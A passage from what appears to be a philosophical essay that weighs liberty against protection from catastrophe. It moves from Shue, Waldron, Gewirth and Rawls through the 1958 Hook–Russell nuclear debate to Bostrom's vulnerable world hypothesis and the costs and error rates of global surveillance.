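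On Shue's view, the closed policy described earlier would be much more damaging than it first appears. Without freedom of speech and association, people cannot criticise officials together or organise to replace them, so they would also lose most of their participation for a hundred years. They would be slightly safer from extinction, but their safety from their own government would depend on its goodwill.

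### When basic rights collide

Shue allows only non-basic rights to be sacrificed for other rights. In the notes to *Basic Rights* he called the enjoyment of basic rights "an all-or-nothing matter", because each is necessary to the others. Taken strictly, this means that a government that gives up either security or participation to protect the other ends up with neither. The theory then offers no guidance when a government is forced to choose between basic rights.

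Authorities sometimes have to choose between protecting a basic liberty and protecting lives. If a deadly infection reaches a port, for example, they may have to confine the port's inhabitants for six weeks or let the disease spread. García-Gibson suggested comparing the number of lives at stake when two policies both protect the right to life, but this comparison leaves out the harm confinement does to people who would survive either way.

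The strict reading is hard to accept because protection comes in degrees. No police force prevents every murder, yet people in peaceful countries have some security. If basic rights can be more or less secure, the authorities can ask which choice would best protect those rights as a whole, and for how long. Shue's account of participation then gives a reason to treat some restrictions as worse than others. People confined to their city can still demand their release if newspapers publish, courts sit and elections go ahead. If the government also suspends elections and closes the newspapers, people lose the means of getting their other rights back.

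Shue's definition also limits the demands of security, because a right guarantees something only against standard threats, which are dangers that are common and serious but can be remedied. A government therefore does not violate anyone's right to security by failing to protect people from a one-in-a-billion danger. An engineered epidemic that threatens human extinction is a harder case. None has occurred, so it is not a common danger, but it could become one if thousands of laboratories were able to make the virus.

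### Does security come before other rights?

Waldron used Shue's analysis to ask whether security, as a precondition of rights, takes priority over them. The question became urgent after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when many people thought they would be safer with fewer civil liberties.

The answer depends partly on the kind of danger people face. Shue argues that insecurity is so damaging because it gives some people power over others, as when a gang threatens to burn the houses of anyone who votes. Terrorists who bomb a train usually make no such demand of the passengers. They kill some people and frighten many more, but the survivors can still vote and worship the following week. An engineered virus involves no demands at all, and it threatens rights only in the sense that, in the words of a post from Oxford University Press, "there are no functioning political rights for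 the prematurely dead". That is true, but it gives survival no more priority than the argument from necessity already did. A state or terrorist group that used a doomsday weapon for blackmail would be closer to Shue's case, since it could demand that people give up anything.

Green's notes contain a Hobbesian argument that rights depend on security in a more radical way. Suppose that everyone is permitted to do whatever is necessary to preserve themselves, and that people are more dangerous to one another where nobody organises security. People in such a place are then permitted to attack each other in more circumstances. Since nobody has a right against an attack that the attacker is permitted to make, people there have fewer rights, as well as less protection for the rights they have. This is a reason to prevent the collapse of public order. It has little bearing on whether to make a stable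 country slightly safer, because citizens there have no general permission to attack one another.

Waldron's *Safety and Security* observes that people discussing trade-offs between liberty and security define liberty carefully but almost never ask what security means. Waldron, as quoted in Wolfendale's *Moral Security* (2017), defined security as protection of a person's "basic mode of life", together with reasonable protection against fear and some assurance that this will continue. Wolfendale agrees that security must include more than physical safety, because people also need enough stability to make long-term plans, and says that theories which leave this out confuse survival with security.

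The more broadly security is defined, the more plausible it is that rights depend on it. But if security includes a settled way of life, a measure that improves physical safety by abolishing free speech also makes people less secure in another respect. Showing that rights depend on security in this broad sense does not show that they depend on a small improvement in physical safety. Liora Lazarus, in *The Right to Security* (2015), sees similar problems in treating security as a "meta-right" that supports other rights, and argues for a specific, narrow right instead. A narrow right is easier to enforce and makes it harder for governments to present any restriction they favour as necessary for everyone's freedom.

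If security is a basic right, people injured by security measures have that right too. Waldron, in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), contrasts accepting a restriction for one's own safety, as with seat belts, with making a minority bear the burden for everyone else's safety. In July 2005 police officers on the London Underground shot and killed Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, after mistaking him for a terrorist. In 2002 American officials had the Canadian engineer Maher Arar flown to Jordan and taken to Syria, where the authorities imprisoned him for a year and beat him with an electrical cable. Both men lost their own security, not just some liberty, to measures meant to protect others.

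Measures against extinction are closer to seat belt laws in one respect, since everyone they restrict also gains from the lower risk. But they can impose very unequal burdens. If a government imprisons a few hundred biologists to prevent an epidemic, the biologists share the benefit with eight billion people but bear nearly all the harm.

Waldron argues that being committed to a right means being willing to go without the small increases in safety that would come from violating it. In his view, a very large increase in danger may be a reason to rethink some rights, but not all of them. He argues that lawmakers made some rights absolute, such as the right not to be tortured, because frightened and angry people would be tempted to set them aside.

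### Who could guarantee basic rights everywhere?

Shue described basic rights as minimum demands that each person can reasonably make on the rest of humanity. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, defends Shue's case for a right to subsistence against one kind of criticism, but argues that it also implies something Shue would not want: a right to a world government and a duty to establish one. A world government would need coercive power, which would undermine other rights that follow from the same argument. The argument therefore produces a set of rights that nobody could guarantee all at once.

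The people most likely to starve or murder a population often include its own rulers, and sometimes those of neighboring countries. Guaranteeing everyone protection against these threats would therefore require an institution able to overrule any government on earth. But that institution could then imprison people or take their food, and they would have no foreign country to flee to. Participation would be a weak safeguard, since each voter would be one among billions.

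A defender of Shue can answer that a guarantee does not have to come from a single government. States could protect basic rights by treaty, inspect one another and take in refugees, while remaining able to resist any member that tried to dominate the rest. This would leave gaps, but so do national governments, and Shue requires protection only against standard threats.

The answer is less comforting when the threat is human extinction. A treaty against famine can fail in one country and still protect everyone else, but if a treaty against extinction-level viruses fails in one country, everyone may die. People who want a nearly complete guarantee of human survival therefore have a stronger reason than Shue to seek power over every state, and they have the same difficulty explaining who would guarantee rights against that power.

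### Freedom and well-being as conditions of action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth asked what people need in order to act, rather than what they need to enjoy rights. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts does so for a purpose that seems good to them. To act successfully, they need freedom, meaning control over their own behaviour, and well-being, meaning the abilities and conditions that action requires. Gewirth concluded that all agents must therefore regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary goods and claim a right to both. Because they base this claim only on having purposes to pursue, they must accept that everyone else with purposes has the same right.

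This resembles the argument from necessity, but it counts freedom among the necessary things. A person kept permanently unconscious survives but cannot pursue any end. If willing an end means willing whatever is needed to act, people must will some freedom as well as their own survival.

Many critics reject Gewirth's step from needing something to having a right to it. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected that claims to rights make sense only in societies with established rules for making them. Not every society has had such rules, though people in all societies have needed food and freedom. If MacIntyre is right, Gewirth has shown that every agent has reason to want these goods, but not that other people must respect or provide them.

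Gewirth argued that when rights conflict, priority goes to the right whose object is more necessary for action. Life, health and mental balance come first, because people can hardly act without them. Next comes protection against losing what one already has, for example through theft or lies. Lower still are goods that make people more capable, such as education and a higher income. Under this ranking, someone may lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding, and a government may tax prosperous people to feed the starving.

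Under this rule, a government could stop a biologist from publishing a paper if publication would certainly lead to many deaths. But Gewirth also distinguished losing the freedom to do a particular thing from losing long-term control over one's behaviour, as slaves do. Slavery leaves people almost as unable to act for their own purposes as death does. The ranking therefore puts survival above many particular freedoms, but not above freedom as a whole.

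The closed policy falls somewhere between these cases. It would only slightly lower the chance of extinction, which is very different from saving people from certain death. Gewirth's rule ranks goods by how necessary they are for action, but it provides no way to compare a small chance of losing a more necessary good with the certain loss of a less necessary one.

Gewirth argued that some rights must be respected even when violating them would prevent many deaths. In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), he imagines terrorists who will attack a distant city with nuclear weapons unless a man tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that her right against this is absolute and that her son must refuse. If the terrorists then destroy the city, they are responsible for the deaths, because they chose to carry out the threat. This reasoning is less helpful for dangers that nobody chooses to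 bring about. If a government refuses to act on the risk of a laboratory accident and a virus escapes, there is no terrorist whose later choice causes the deaths.

### Liberty limited for the sake of liberty

Rawls gave liberty priority over social and economic gains, but he thought liberty needs public order. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a government may limit freedom of conscience only when it can reasonably expect that leaving it unlimited would damage the order the government has a duty to maintain. People need this order to pursue their aims and meet their obligations as they understand them, so a believer can accept the limit without agreeing that order matters more than faith.

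Rawls required a government to base its expectation of harm on observation and reasoning that everyone can accept, including uncontroversial scientific methods. Thomas Aquinas had defended the death penalty for heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than forging money. Rawls objected that commonly accepted reasoning cannot establish the harm to souls. Forecasts of extinction, unlike Aquinas's claim, can be assessed by ordinary argument. But experts often disagree widely about them, so a government that relied on a disputed estimate would have trouble meeting Rawls's standard.

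Rawls gives liberty priority only under reasonably favourable conditions. Conditions are favourable when a society's traditions, its skill in running institutions and its economy would allow it to establish the basic liberties if its people had the political will. Without such conditions, a government may limit liberty, but only as far as it must to bring about conditions in which everyone can enjoy the liberties in full. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he added that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs might come before the liberties, at least insofar as meeting those needs is necessary for people to understand and use their rights. This is close to Shue's argument for subsistence.

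A society recovering from nuclear war might fail to meet these conditions. A rich and stable democracy facing a 1 per cent chance of extinction over a century meets them, so the danger alone would not suspend the priority of liberty there.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned Rawls's scheme, in which liberty may be limited only for the sake of liberty, in *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973). Rawls had said that rules of debate restrict when people may speak to give everyone a more useful freedom of speech. Hart replied that such rules give up the freedom to interrupt for something more valuable, the chance to communicate, and so require a judgement about value, not only about the amount of liberty. He also pointed out that many reasonable laws restrict liberty to prevent pain or distress, which Rawls's rule has difficulty explaining.

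Hart's second point creates a problem for anyone who argues that Rawls's rule supports protecting survival because death ends liberty. Poverty, illness and injury also limit what people can do. If preventing every such harm counts as protecting liberty, the rule no longer excludes the economic gains Rawls meant it to exclude.

Hart also doubted that self-interested people would choose to give liberty priority. Some might give up political rights for a time if an authoritarian government could make them much richer. Hart suspected that Rawls relied on an unstated ideal of a public-spirited citizen who values political activity and service to others too highly to exchange them for material goods.

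Rawls accepted that Hart had found serious gaps, and tried to fill them in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*. He replaced the demand for the most extensive liberty possible with a demand for a "fully adequate" scheme of particular liberties, and he denied that liberty in general has special priority. To settle conflicts between liberties, he asked how much each contributes to people's capacity to understand and act on principles of justice, and to their capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Rules of debate now count as regulating speech rather than restricting it, since everyone may still express any opinion when their turn comes.

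This answers much of Hart's complaint about measuring liberty. It also deals with some of the harmful conduct that troubled Hart, because a government does not need a liberty-based reason to restrict a freedom that is not on the list, such as freedom to keep dangerous viruses at home. Rawls largely accepted Hart's suspicion about why people should give liberty priority, and he made the ideal explicit. Citizens give the basic liberties priority because they think of themselves as free and equal people who have these two capacities. Someone who cares more about safety or wealth than about living as such a citizen can consistently reject the argument.

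Rawls used the revised theory to set a very demanding test for suppressing political speech. American courts had allowed the government to punish speech that created a clear and present danger of serious harm, but Rawls thought it was not enough to consider how bad and how near the danger was. In his view, suppressing free political speech partly suspends democracy, so a government may do it only in a "constitutional crisis of the requisite kind", in which free institutions cannot work effectively or take the measures needed to preserve themselves. An epidemic that killed millions would not satisfy the test as long as the legislature could meet, pass quarantine laws and listen to its critics.

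Rawls's test, which allows a government to suppress political speech only in a constitutional crisis, may be too strict for dangers that democracies handle badly. A legislature can hold regular debates and elections while refusing, year after year, to pay for protection against an engineered virus. Under the test, this would not be a constitutional crisis, even if the virus then killed everyone. But suppressing political speech would also silence people who were demanding better protection and anyone who had noticed that the government's measures did not work. The test protects argument about justice and policy, not every kind of publication, so a government could ban instructions for making the virus without a constitutional crisis. It would need one to ban an article arguing that the ban was a mistake.

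## Can it be reasonable to risk extinction for the sake of freedom?

Rawls asked when a government may limit freedom to protect free institutions. During the Cold War, philosophers argued about whether to protect free institutions with weapons that might kill everyone. By 1958 both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs. Some people in the West wanted to give up nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own and came to rule the world. Others thought Soviet rule would be so bad that they would rather risk a nuclear war.

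### Jaspers on the bomb and total rule

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had lived under the Nazis, one of the tyrannies he wrote about. According to Time's *Books* (1961), they were about to send him and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945 when the American army captured Heidelberg. Soon afterwards he wrote that if Britain and America also fell under a dictatorship, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation" (quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*). He believed that nobody can enslave people forever, but found this a very distant comfort.

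Jaspers returned to the subject in *The Future of Mankind* (published in German in 1958 and in English in 1961). According to Bousquet's *Nuclear existentialism* (2024), Jaspers thought humanity would probably destroy itself unless it abolished war. Fear might postpone the disaster, but sooner or later someone would miscalculate or become desperate. He considered total rule, which Hitler and Stalin had tried to establish, an equal danger because it takes away people's power to decide how to live. He wrote, "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

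Jaspers concluded that survival does not justify every sacrifice. He thought that people are most fully human when they risk their lives for something beyond life, and that for the sake of a life worth living they may stake "individual life as well as all life". He therefore rejected surrender to totalitarian rule as a way of escaping the bomb.

Jaspers didn't want anyone to have to make this choice. He hoped that fear of the bomb would lead people to change morally, and that better politics would follow. According to Andren, Jaspers envisioned states cooperating through treaties and shared institutions that limited their sovereignty. He rejected world government because he believed it would take conquest to establish and despotism to maintain.

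If extinction and total rule are equally bad, people should choose whichever course is least likely to lead to either. Refusing to surrender would be right if surrender made total rule almost certain and refusal carried only a small chance of extinction, but wrong if the probabilities were reversed.

Jaspers also gave a reason to doubt that total rule and extinction are equally bad. According to Time, he thought that people blackmailed into slavery might eventually recover their freedom, and that a nuclear war might leave survivors. But extinction would leave nobody to recover anything. A tyranny that ends is therefore less bad than extinction, unless life under it is so terrible that it outweighs all the free life that follows. Jaspers may have thought life would be that terrible under completed total rule, which he called an artificial horror, worse than the life of animals in nature. But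 no government, including the Soviet Union of 1958, had ever controlled people so completely.

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born American political scientist, admired Jaspers's book but questioned whether sacrifice in a nuclear war could have meaning. In *Death in the Nuclear Age* (1961), he observed that people find meaning in dying for a cause partly because others will benefit and remember them. A soldier who dies defending a city leaves the city behind. If a war destroys the city, its people and everyone who might have heard of them, no one is left to benefit from the soldier's death or remember it. This is a strong objection to fighting a war that will kill everyone, but a weaker one to risking such a war, because if the war does not happen, people will be alive to enjoy the freedom that the risk protected.

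### The exchange between Hook and Russell

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell helped lead the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. According to *The Quick and the Dead*, a May 1958 editorial in Worldview, the campaign believed that nuclear weapons were sure to destroy humanity if nothing changed, and that the West should therefore risk a period of Soviet dominance. Christianity Today's *Cover Story* quotes a February 1958 report that Russell expected disarmament to bring Communist domination and preferred this to the prospect of nuclear war.

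Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked this position on 7 April in *A Foreign Policy for Survival*, in the American magazine The New Leader. Russell replied on 26 May, and Hook's answer, *A Free Man's Choice*, followed in the same issue. BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, lists another exchange in July, with Russell's *Freedom to Survive* and Hook's *Bertrand Russell Retreats*.

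Russell would accept Communist rule if the only alternative was a war that would end humanity. He says in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought a world under Russia so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Hook did hold that a life "worthy of man" requires more than staying alive (Miller, *Sidney Hook*). But Russell's summary leaves out that Hook did not expect to face this choice, because he was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He was defending a risk that he believed to be small.

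Russell had once been willing to risk war himself. Perkins (1994) describes how, while only the United States had nuclear weapons, Russell hoped it would threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Hook reminded readers of this in 1962. Russell's earlier and later positions are consistent in that both times he was willing to give up a great deal to protect humanity's survival. A war in the late 1940s would have killed millions without ending humanity, and he hoped the threat would lead to a settlement that prevented worse wars later. By 1958 he thought a war might kill everyone.

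### Where they disagreed

Hook and Russell disagreed about whether a worldwide tyranny would end. Russell argued that nobody knows the future, and that it might be far better than the past as long as people survive. For example, he called the times of the Mongol ruler Genghis Khan horrible but admired those of Genghis's grandson Kublai Khan, who came to power 33 years after Genghis died. Russell admitted that Hook could have given many counterexamples and that history could not settle the question. He relied instead on the thought that any chance of a better world depends on hope, though he did not regard this as a logical argument.

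Hook (1962) argued in Partisan Review that this Communist tyranny would be unusually hard to remove. He pointed out that people who resisted Hitler could count on countries that were still free or still hostile to Germany. He also expected a Communist government to set up false resistance groups to trap real opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered the resistance. Hook added that anyone who had disarmed because refusal meant destruction would have the same reason to give in to this threat.

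This last point is not quite right, because Russell was willing to surrender to save humanity, and a threat against one region would leave humanity alive. He could consistently give in to a threat against humanity and resist a threat against a region. In practice, though, few people would hide a rebel if it might get their city destroyed, so Hook had good reason to doubt that an uprising would succeed. His reasons apply less well to change that starts with the rulers. Kublai Khan did not come to power through a popular revolt, and a ruler who controls the police can order them to stop arresting people.

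They also disagreed about what life under Communist rule would be worth. Hook saw the Cold War as a struggle over people's freedom to choose their own way of life, to refuse tyranny and to be different. Russell wrote in the preface to *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) that opinions about the merits of the two systems were irrelevant to the dangers of nuclear war. That is true of measures that would make both sides safer without changing how either lived, such as a treaty to stop testing bombs, but it cannot be true of surrender, because nobody can decide whether surrender would be worse than risking nuclear war without asking what life would be like afterwards.

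Life in the Soviet bloc was often frightening and sometimes short, but most people there went on working, falling in love and having children. This makes it hard to believe that most of them would have been better off dead, though it doesn't prove that they thought their lives good, since people have many reasons for not ending their lives. Hook's strongest examples, the camps and the crushing of the Hungarian revolt in 1956, show how much people can suffer under such a government, but not that everyone's life under it is worthless.

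The third disagreement was about probabilities. The campaign was much too confident in claiming that destruction was certain. Worldview thought that the balance of terror would probably hold and that an accident was the most likely cause of a war. A war in 1958 would also probably not have ended humanity. Bousquet argues that extinction became conceivable only with the large arsenals of the mid-1960s, when smoke from burning cities might have ruined harvests across the world. If so, Hook and Russell were arguing partly about a danger that did not yet exist.

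Hook's most important claim was that being ready to fight made both disasters less likely. A Soviet leader who expected the West to give in would have no reason to agree to controlled disarmament and might make one demand after another. If the West was ready to retaliate, the Soviet Union would neither attack nor get its way by threats. Hook and Russell could then have supported the same policy while disagreeing about which disaster was worse.

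A true belief can be dangerous to announce. Russell may have been right that Communist rule would be better than extinction, yet by saying so he may have made Communist rule more likely. But Hook's policy works only if deterrence does. It offers no protection against a faulty radar or a ruler who, like Hitler at the end, does not care how many people die with him. Hook's argument also supports threatening to retaliate much better than it supports carrying out the threat, because if the Soviet Union had launched everything it had, firing back could not have saved anyone's freedom.

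### Choosing for other people

Many people admire someone who would rather die than live in servitude. The American editor Irving Kristol asked whether no world might sometimes be better than some worlds. He argued that the bomb had not really changed the question, because its victims would be no more dead than the soldiers of earlier wars. That is true, but earlier wars left other people alive. An editorial in *Worldview* replied to Kristol that people may choose to die so that others may live, but that nobody may take part in "the suicide of the human race". In *On Revolution* (1963), the political theorist Hannah Arendt also insisted that risking one's own life for one's country and descendants is very different from risking the existence of the species for them.

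Voters' approval may not give a government the right to risk extinction, because the risk also falls on people who cannot vote in its elections. Americans were about 6 per cent of the world's population in 1958, and a nuclear war could have killed people in India and Brazil who had no vote in Washington or Moscow. It is doubtful that even a worldwide vote could authorize the risk. Majorities may decide many things for people who disagree, partly because the losers can try to reverse the decision later, which would be impossible after extinction.

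Parents are supposed to make decisions for their children in the children's interest. A doctor who can save a sick child does not refuse because the child will grow up under a dictator. A parent who chose certain death for a child would have to believe that life under the dictator would be worse than no life at all. But parents who flee a dictatorship with a child, across a guarded border or in a small boat, accept some risk that the child will die, and many people would think this is right if the danger is low and the life they are leaving is bad enough. So it can be reasonable to risk someone else's life for that person's freedom, even without their consent.

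People not yet born are harder to speak for. If humanity dies out, they will never exist, so it seems that none of them could complain, whereas people born into a tyranny could. This does not show that future people give us a reason to prevent tyranny but none to prevent extinction. If the choice was between extinction and surrender, people born under the tyranny would owe their existence to the surrender. As long as their lives were worth living, they could hardly wish that their ancestors had chosen extinction. They might still wish that their ancestors had taken a small risk of extinction to stay free, although the people born after that gamble would probably have been different people.

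People who would accept servitude for safety are choosing for others too. If the West had submitted to Soviet rule, it would have handed over the people the secret police wanted first, and many of them would have lost their lives as well as their freedom. Children would have grown up under a government their parents had accepted for them. A government that takes total control of its own people to prevent a catastrophe also makes the choice for them, even if it keeps them alive.

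Extinction leaves people with fewer choices than servitude. Under a tyrant, people who would rather die than submit can still resist, but extinction also kills those who would rather live in servitude. Survivors can also change their minds and try to win their freedom back. These differences shrink if the tyranny punishes whole towns for one person's resistance, or raises children so that they never learn what freedom is. If it could do this forever, surrender would be nearly as final as extinction. The need for consent is therefore a stronger objection to causing extinction than to causing servitude, but not necessarily a stronger objection to a tiny risk of extinction than to certain servitude for everyone.

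Being able to argue about the options matters more when nobody can obtain everyone's consent. In 1958 Congress banned public funding for studies of how the United States might surrender. A reader's letter in *Liberty or Death* suggested that Congress go further and jail those responsible for such studies for "incipient treason", on the grounds that every citizen has a duty to die rather than accept defeat. Even if citizens have that duty, it concerns their own lives. Jailing people for studying surrender would also have taken away some of the freedom the country was preparing to fight for.

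### What the end of the Soviet bloc shows

Hardly anyone in 1958 expected Communist rule in Europe to end within a generation or so. An editorial that year in the American journal Christianity and Crisis called Communism "irreversible", though "not unchangeable". In 1989 Communist governments fell across eastern Europe, mostly with little bloodshed, and in 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved after 74 years of Communist rule. Czechoslovakia held a free election in 1990, so a child who was eight in Prague in 1958 could vote in it at forty.

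The Soviet collapse refutes the claim that a government with a huge secret police, a single legal party and nuclear weapons can never fall. It also shows how change can begin at the top. The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, relaxed censorship and did not send troops to save the Communist governments of eastern Europe. Hook argued that an underground resistance could not succeed, but this did not rule out change from the top.

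But Jaspers and Hook most feared a tyranny that ruled the whole world, and the Soviet bloc never did. People in eastern Europe listened to foreign radio stations and could compare their lives with life in the West. In the summer of 1989, thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary to Austria. The Soviet government also had to pay for a military rivalry with much richer countries. Historians disagree about how much each of these things mattered, but none of them would have existed if the Soviet Union had ruled the world, so its collapse doesn't show that a world tyranny would have collapsed too. Even a tyranny that doesn't rule the world can last a long time. The government of North Korea has survived since 1948 beside a country that is now rich and free. Modern surveillance might also help a future tyranny last, which worries the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

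The peaceful end of the Cold War doesn't prove that Hook was right to accept the risk of war, either. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If Kennedy was right, the world was lucky, and accepting that risk could still have been reckless even though it turned out well.

The record is some evidence of the size of the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 per cent every year, the chance of getting from 1958 to 1991 without one would have been only about 3 per cent. Nobody would have been left to observe a war that killed everyone, but smaller nuclear wars would have left many witnesses, and none took place. The campaign therefore seems to have been wrong to think destruction nearly certain. An annual risk of 1 per cent is much harder to rule out, since it would have given a 72 per cent chance of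 reaching 1991 without a nuclear war. At that rate, a nuclear war becomes more likely than not within 70 years.

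## Would surveillance strong enough to prevent catastrophe be worth its cost?

Only a few governments have ever been able to start a nuclear war, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention gave ordinary people similar power. He argues that the only general protection against such individuals might be constant surveillance of everyone.

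### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity hasn't drawn one yet to luck rather than careful policy. Once a ball is drawn, nobody can put it back.

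Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom then changes one fact and supposes Szilard had realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

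Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why, which would have spread the secret. A government that believed him might have closed every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out what the danger was. Physicists abroad would have made the same discovery. Once explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers and executed people on the spot for keeping forbidden materials. Bostrom regards this as the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

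Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but nobody knew that before investigating. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

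An invention can make the world vulnerable even if it is fairly hard to use, as long as one use does enough damage. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities might survive. If they could instead make a virus that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

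### Devastation short of extinction

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. That share is more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. The Great Depression reduced world output by 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss lasted only a few years.

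A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of the population would be terrible, but the argument from necessity does not apply to it in its original form, because the survivors could go on pursuing their ends. A defender of surveillance therefore has to compare the deaths and poverty that the catastrophe would cause with the harm of watching everyone, including the chance that the watchers become tyrants.

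Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he thought it would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections. He expected even people who deeply distrust government surveillance to accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He seems right about most people. But the lower threshold also makes the hypothesis easier to meet, since many more inventions could kill 15 per cent of humanity than could kill everyone. Someone who finds the hypothesis plausible for that reason should not defend surveillance as though the alternative were extinction.

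### Why narrower measures might fail

Bostrom considers several milder measures and finds that each would work against some inventions but not others. Censorship cannot stop other people from making the same discovery, and steering research away from dangerous subjects mostly delays discoveries. Governments can control uranium, but not items as common as batteries and windowpanes. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

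Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use a new weapon for mass murder would lower the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, and he treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could use it to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If one person could kill everyone, reducing the number of willing users from 8,000 to 4,000 would achieve almost nothing.

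The remaining option is to use surveillance to catch people while they are preparing an attack. This would not stop a government from launching a nuclear war, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. It would not prevent scientific mistakes either. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

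Bostrom therefore pairs surveillance with global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states. Surveillance might require such governance, because a virus released in a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

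### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates what very intensive surveillance might look like with the "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI software examines the wearer's hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to an officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigator needs them. Officials do not need to break anyone's encryption, because the cameras record what people type.

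Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about US$140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. There were about 7.7 billion people when he wrote, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). At purchasing-power rates, which allow for lower prices in poorer countries, it was about 0.8 per cent (of roughly $135 trillion), so his claim holds only by this second measure. Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and computers, which sell for similar prices everywhere, while purchasing-power rates are more relevant to the wages of local officers. Governments already spend about twice as much on their armed forces, and Bostrom suggests that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

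The financial cost is therefore unlikely to be the main objection. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and make people more guarded and conventional. He says very little about these objections because he thinks they are already well known, and he says this doesn't mean they are weak.

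Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He doesn't say whether the world should build the system, all things considered. The Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* goes further in its headline, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, though it also quotes Bostrom as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He does argue that a general ability to survive black balls would require mass surveillance, but someone can accept that and still think that such an ability would mean giving up too much.

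### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. One in a million among 8 billion people would be 8,000 plotters. Even a surveillance system that wrongly identified only 0.1 per cent of innocent people as plotters would produce about 8 million innocent suspects, or 1,000 for every plotter.

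Bostrom suggests that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Keeping to that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, and governments would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. If each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, this would save 10,000 lives for every innocent prisoner. Many people would accept that in an emergency. But the comparison depends on knowing that such a weapon exists and that the plotters would use it. If there were only a 1 per cent chance of this, the innocent prisoners would still lose their freedom, but the expected number of lives saved for each of them would fall from 10,000 to 100.

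A false alarm need not lead to prison. Bostrom suggests that the authorities might only keep weak suspects away from dangerous materials, or require tags only for suspects. In another version, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the police see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. These checks would make each mistake less harmful, but they take time. If an officer spent five minutes reviewing each wearer once a year, the world would need about 370,000 full-time officers. If the software raised an alarm about each wearer once a day, the world would need about 135 million, and the whole budget of $140 a person would pay each officer about $8,300 a year, with nothing left for equipment.

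The system would also miss some plotters. If it caught 99 per cent of them, 80 would remain free. Whether that is good enough depends on the weapon. If each of the 80 killed a million people, 80 million would die, which is about 1 per cent of humanity and far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If any one of them could kill everyone, catching the other 7,920 would not be enough. To keep the chance of missing even one plotter below 1 per cent, the system's chance of missing each plotter would have to be about one in a million.

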